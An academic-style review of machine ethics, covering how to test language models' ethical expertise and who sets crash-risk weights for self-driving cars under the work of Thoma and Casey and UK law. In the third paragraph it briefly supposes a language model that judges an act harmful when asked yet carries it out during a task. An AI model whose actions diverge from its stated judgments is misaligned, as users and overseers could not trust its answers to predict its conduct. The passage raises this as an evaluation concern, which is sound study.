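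The Andersons' MedEthEx program, which Sharkey describes, raised a simpler form of the same problem. It learned when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, using cases in which people had already made the "ethically correct" decision. It did not learn from the results of its own advice. A language model can be trained on graders' judgments of its own answers. But the graders or their employers still choose the standard, whereas Reed's ethical expert must be willing to doubt her own standard.

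Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that traditional criteria for artificial moral agents are obsolete for language models. Older frameworks often assumed that one could inspect the mechanism, but language models have opaque internal states and partly random outputs. He proposes ten functional criteria instead, including moral concordance and sensitivity to context. His objection applies to only part of the expertise criterion. A developer knows whether a released model's parameters can change, but nobody can easily tell from the parameters whether a change has made the model ethically wiser or merely more agreeable. The evidence for that has to come from the model's behaviour.

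Most of that evidence concerns single answers. Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) reports a study in which Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu gave four models (GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude) a range of ethical dilemmas and compared their responses with human responses. The results indicate that Asimov's first law, which Winfield's team had recognised in its own robot's rule, may guide the models too. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mainly test whether models can match human judgements, and may not adequately assess the moral reasoning that real use requires. Testing judgements or reasoning in this way would not reveal ethical expertise in Miller and colleagues' sense. To find that expertise, researchers would have to follow one system through many cases and see whether its bad decisions led to better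 ones.

They would also have to look at what the system does, not only what it answers. A language model might correctly judge an act harmful when asked about it, yet still carry it out during a task. Winfield's robot could not have failed this way, because its danger scores directly determined its action. The possibility that a model's answers and actions conflict is also a problem for anyone who would replace the expertise criterion with a test based on reasons. Language models supply reasons fluently, but a reason explains an action only if it influenced that action.

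## Who makes the choice when a self-driving car must put someone at risk?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's question of who decides also applies to self-driving cars, although no title in their paper's reference list concerns them. Winfield's robot moved between H and H2 under software that other people had written, and a car that can't avoid endangering somebody on a public road is in a similar position. Two months after the paper appeared in print, *Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017), which Miller co-wrote, took up the ethical responsibilities of the engineers who design these cars.

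### A reaction and a policy

Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, gives a standard version of the crash dilemma. A child runs in front of a driverless car that is going too fast to stop. The car can either hit the child or swerve so violently that it overturns with its passenger inside. The dilemma comes from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. About 90% of people say they would divert it, but in one study only a quarter would do so if the one person were their romantic partner. Only 68% of professional philosophers would divert it in the original problem, so engineers have no settled answer to copy.

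A human driver has only a fraction of a second to react, so her response is closer to a reflex than to a decision. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that we often excuse people in such situations for not following guidelines, because they have so little time to reflect. Designers have plenty of time, and their decision applies to every car that runs the software. They also cannot avoid responsibility for the choice by leaving out a rule for it, as Winfield's team did for H and H2. Casey quotes the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who regard such an omission as "knowingly relinquishing the important responsibility we have to try to control" such systems.

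In an invented example, braking in lane carries a 2% risk of killing a pedestrian, while swerving into a barrier carries a 3% risk of killing the passenger. The software multiplies each risk by a weight for that person's death and performs the manoeuvre with the lower result. With equal weights the car brakes, because 0.02 is less than 0.03. If the pedestrian's death counts double, the car swerves, because 0.04 is more than 0.03. The result changes when the pedestrian's weight passes 1.5 times the passenger's. The only difference between the two cases is the weight, which somebody chose before the trip began.

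If a fleet meets this situation 10,000 times, equal weights lead to about 200 deaths, all of them pedestrians, while the double weight leads to about 300, all of them passengers. One could still defend the double weight by arguing that passengers chose to ride and benefit from the trip, whereas the pedestrians agreed to nothing. Whoever sets the weight has to judge that argument against about a hundred extra deaths, which a driver who swerves by reflex never has to do.

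In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive, Christoph von Hugo, seemed to announce such a weight when he implied that the company's future cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. Within days Mercedes said that he had been misquoted and that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users. The second statement is more appealing, but it gives a programmer no rule for handling 0.02 and 0.03.

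### On whose behalf does the car choose?

Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics*, call driverless cars moral agents "by default", meaning that the cars make decisions with ethical consequences even if nobody designed them to weigh ethical considerations. A car can meet that description by being only an ethical impact agent, the least demanding of Moor's four kinds, though "moral agent" suggests much more. Miller and colleagues would presumably have disliked the phrase, but Winfield and Jirotka don't use it to excuse anyone. They hold that an AI system cannot itself be responsible, and that autonomous systems arguably reflect the values of their designers or, more worryingly, those in their training data.

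Thoma asks whom the machine is choosing for. A machine that can't bear responsibility acts as a "moral proxy" for people. It might stand in for its user, who would otherwise have faced the situation as the driver, or for the designers and regulators who can control many machines at once.

In Thoma's example, a car approaches a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing. Thoma thinks that many drivers, even with time to reflect, would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and that this caution is neither irrational nor immoral. But someone who decides 100,000 such cases at once can expect 300 deaths from staying and 200 from changing, with only about a 0.7%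 chance that changing kills more than 250, so the caution looks unreasonable at that scale. Those who would stay and those who would change both count every life equally, so agreeing on how to weight lives would not end their disagreement.

The case for the user's perspective is that reasonable people differ about such risks, and a company or government shouldn't impose one view on them. Some writers therefore want cars with adjustable ethics settings. Thoma reports Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's objection that everyone might choose a selfish setting even though everyone would prefer all cars to have altruistic ones. A 2016 survey quoted by Winfield and Jirotka gives this objection some support. Participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers at all costs.

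Thoma finds serious problems on both sides. For cars, the designers' and regulators' perspective seems stronger. As she notes, a compulsory setting is paternalistic only if the choice was the user's to begin with, and users have a weak claim to decide how much danger to impose on a stranger at the roadside.

Her argument also raises a problem for the rules that Miller championed, under which designers and users share responsibility for a computing artefact. It seems unfair to blame the owner for a choice she would have rejected when the car follows a fleet policy, or to blame the designers for the additional deaths when the car follows the owner's caution. The problem is smaller where each party is responsible for something different, such as the owner for maintenance and the maker for the driving.

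The best-known attempt to ask the public was the Moral Machine, an online survey that Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They tended to favour humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The main objection to designing cars from such answers is that each question describes one crash with known outcomes, whereas a designer sets a policy for many crashes whose outcomes are uncertain. In Thoma's terms, crowd-sourcing assumes that the car is a proxy for an individual, and her lane-changing example shows why an individual's answer may be a bad policy.

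### What firms have reason to choose

Casey thinks this debate overlooks how companies behave. He imagines five teenagers chasing a ball into the road. The car must either hit them or swerve and overturn with its one passenger inside. In a jurisdiction with strict liability, the firm pays for every injury its car causes, whoever was at fault. One payout is cheaper than five, so a firm that maximises profit will have the car swerve. In a jurisdiction that recognises contributory negligence as a defence, the firm owes the teenagers nothing, because their own carelessness contributed to the accident. It would still have to compensate the passenger, so it will have the car hit the teenagers. The two cases are morally identical, but in the second the law in effect reduces the weight of the teenagers' injuries to zero.

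His real-world evidence comes from Tesla, whose engineers tied Autopilot's speed closely to the posted limit. A slightly higher or lower speed would have changed the risk to millions of passengers and people nearby, yet nobody expected Tesla to commission a treatise on the morally correct speed for each road. The example also suggests that most weighing of risk concerns everyday settings, such as a car's speed or the room it leaves a cyclist, rather than crash dilemmas.

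The argument works best where the law is clear and the penalty predictable. It fits the Mercedes episode, with which Casey opens, less well, because public criticism, not a lawsuit, made the company retreat. Casey does list media backlash among the complications his simple model omits. The model also requires law and moral opinion to be more separate than they are. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, a study of reactions to a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people, offers evidence that the presence of a law can influence people's moral intuitions.

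Casey concludes that citizens, who can change the law, will be the true engineers of machine morality. On his view, the weight in the worked example could come from a legislator who has never seen the car's code.

### When nobody writes the weight

In the worked example, an engineer typed in a number. A driving system built on a neural network, which learns from data, may contain no such number. Winfield and Jirotka consider it more or less impossible to tell from a trained network's internal structure why it made a particular decision, so one might conclude that nobody made the choice.

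The usual reply is that people still choose the data, the objective, the tests and when to release the system. According to Thoma, designers normally specify an objective function, which sets out the system's goals and how to trade them off, and then program or train the system to maximise it. One draft safety principle in the UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) requires any data from human drivers to sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules, so somebody also has to decide whose driving qualifies.

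This reply establishes who is responsible, but it can make those people seem to know more than they do. An engineer who selects a million hours of careful driving to train a network hasn't decided how to weigh a pedestrian's death against a passenger's. The network may have learned a trade-off from drivers who protected themselves by reflex, without anyone at the company noticing.

Testing could reveal some of this. In a simulation, engineers could hold the passenger's risk at 3% and raise the pedestrian's from zero until the car changed its manoeuvre. If the car began to swerve at 1%, it would be treating the pedestrian's death as three times as bad as the passenger's; if it swerved only at 6%, it would be treating the pedestrian's death as half as bad. A real network might not behave consistently enough to yield one number, but that would also be worth knowing. A company that releases the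 car has either accepted the weight it found by testing or chosen to release the car without knowing it.

*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* demands instead that machines have human-level moral agency before they replace humans in making moral decisions. This requirement would keep driverless cars off the road for a long time. It also assumes that only the car could decide. If people set the objective and accept the test results, it makes more sense to require that they can say what they accepted.

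### How British law assigns responsibility

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility by task. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a body of good repute and financial standing with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, the Act provides for a licensed operator who must detect and deal with problems. The Act refers to a vehicle that "has committed a traffic infraction", but the government's response is to suspend, vary or withdraw the authorisation, so the consequences fall on the company.

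Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who could take control but isn't driving. The UK Parliament provided that this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself. This protection normally ends if the car has signalled the user to take over and the time allowed has run out, and it doesn't cover someone who tampers with the equipment to engage the system where it isn't authorised. The rule largely avoids Thoma's problem of unfair sharing, at least in criminal law, because a user isn't liable for a manoeuvre she had no part in choosing.

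Most of this does not yet apply in practice. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The minister responsible, Lightwood (2026), plans to put one before them in 2027, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. A permit scheme for automated passenger services came into force in May 2026. But when Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service that September, the cars had a driver ready to intervene, the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars run under private hire licences, which legally require a human driver, and that nobody had yet used the driverless permit route. Since the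 cars are not authorised under the Act, their drivers don't have the protection it gives a user-in-charge.

The draft principles are relevant to the crash dilemma but do not resolve it. A car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and to other road users, while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under another principle, it should take particular care around those most at risk in a collision. In the worked example, minimising total risk favours braking, with its 2% risk to the pedestrian, but particular care for pedestrians might favour swerving. The draft does not weight the principles in a way that would decide between the two actions, and it leaves the regulated company responsible for compliance.

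The consultation also cites results from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The company reported that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. These figures are good evidence that the technology can benefit pedestrians and cyclists. They don't show how the cars would trade one person's risk against another's, because a car that avoids emergencies protects everybody, whatever weight it gives to each person's safety.

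Some people consulted wanted the principles to require that cars learn from incidents. The UK government left this out because it thinks the requirement belongs elsewhere in the regulatory system, for example in conditions that make the company keep its vehicles up to date and share what it learns. Miller and colleagues made learning from past decisions a condition of ethical decision-making, and here the duty to learn would fall on the company, an organisation of people.

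British law will also restrict what companies may call their cars. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), reports that from 7 January 2027 marketing aimed at UK users may apply words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" only to vehicles that the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves safely and legally. The worry is that looser wording gives drivers dangerous misconceptions about their responsibilities. Miller and colleagues had a similar worry about the word "ethical", but officials have no test for whether a car decides ethically, as they do for whether it drives itself safely on a given road.
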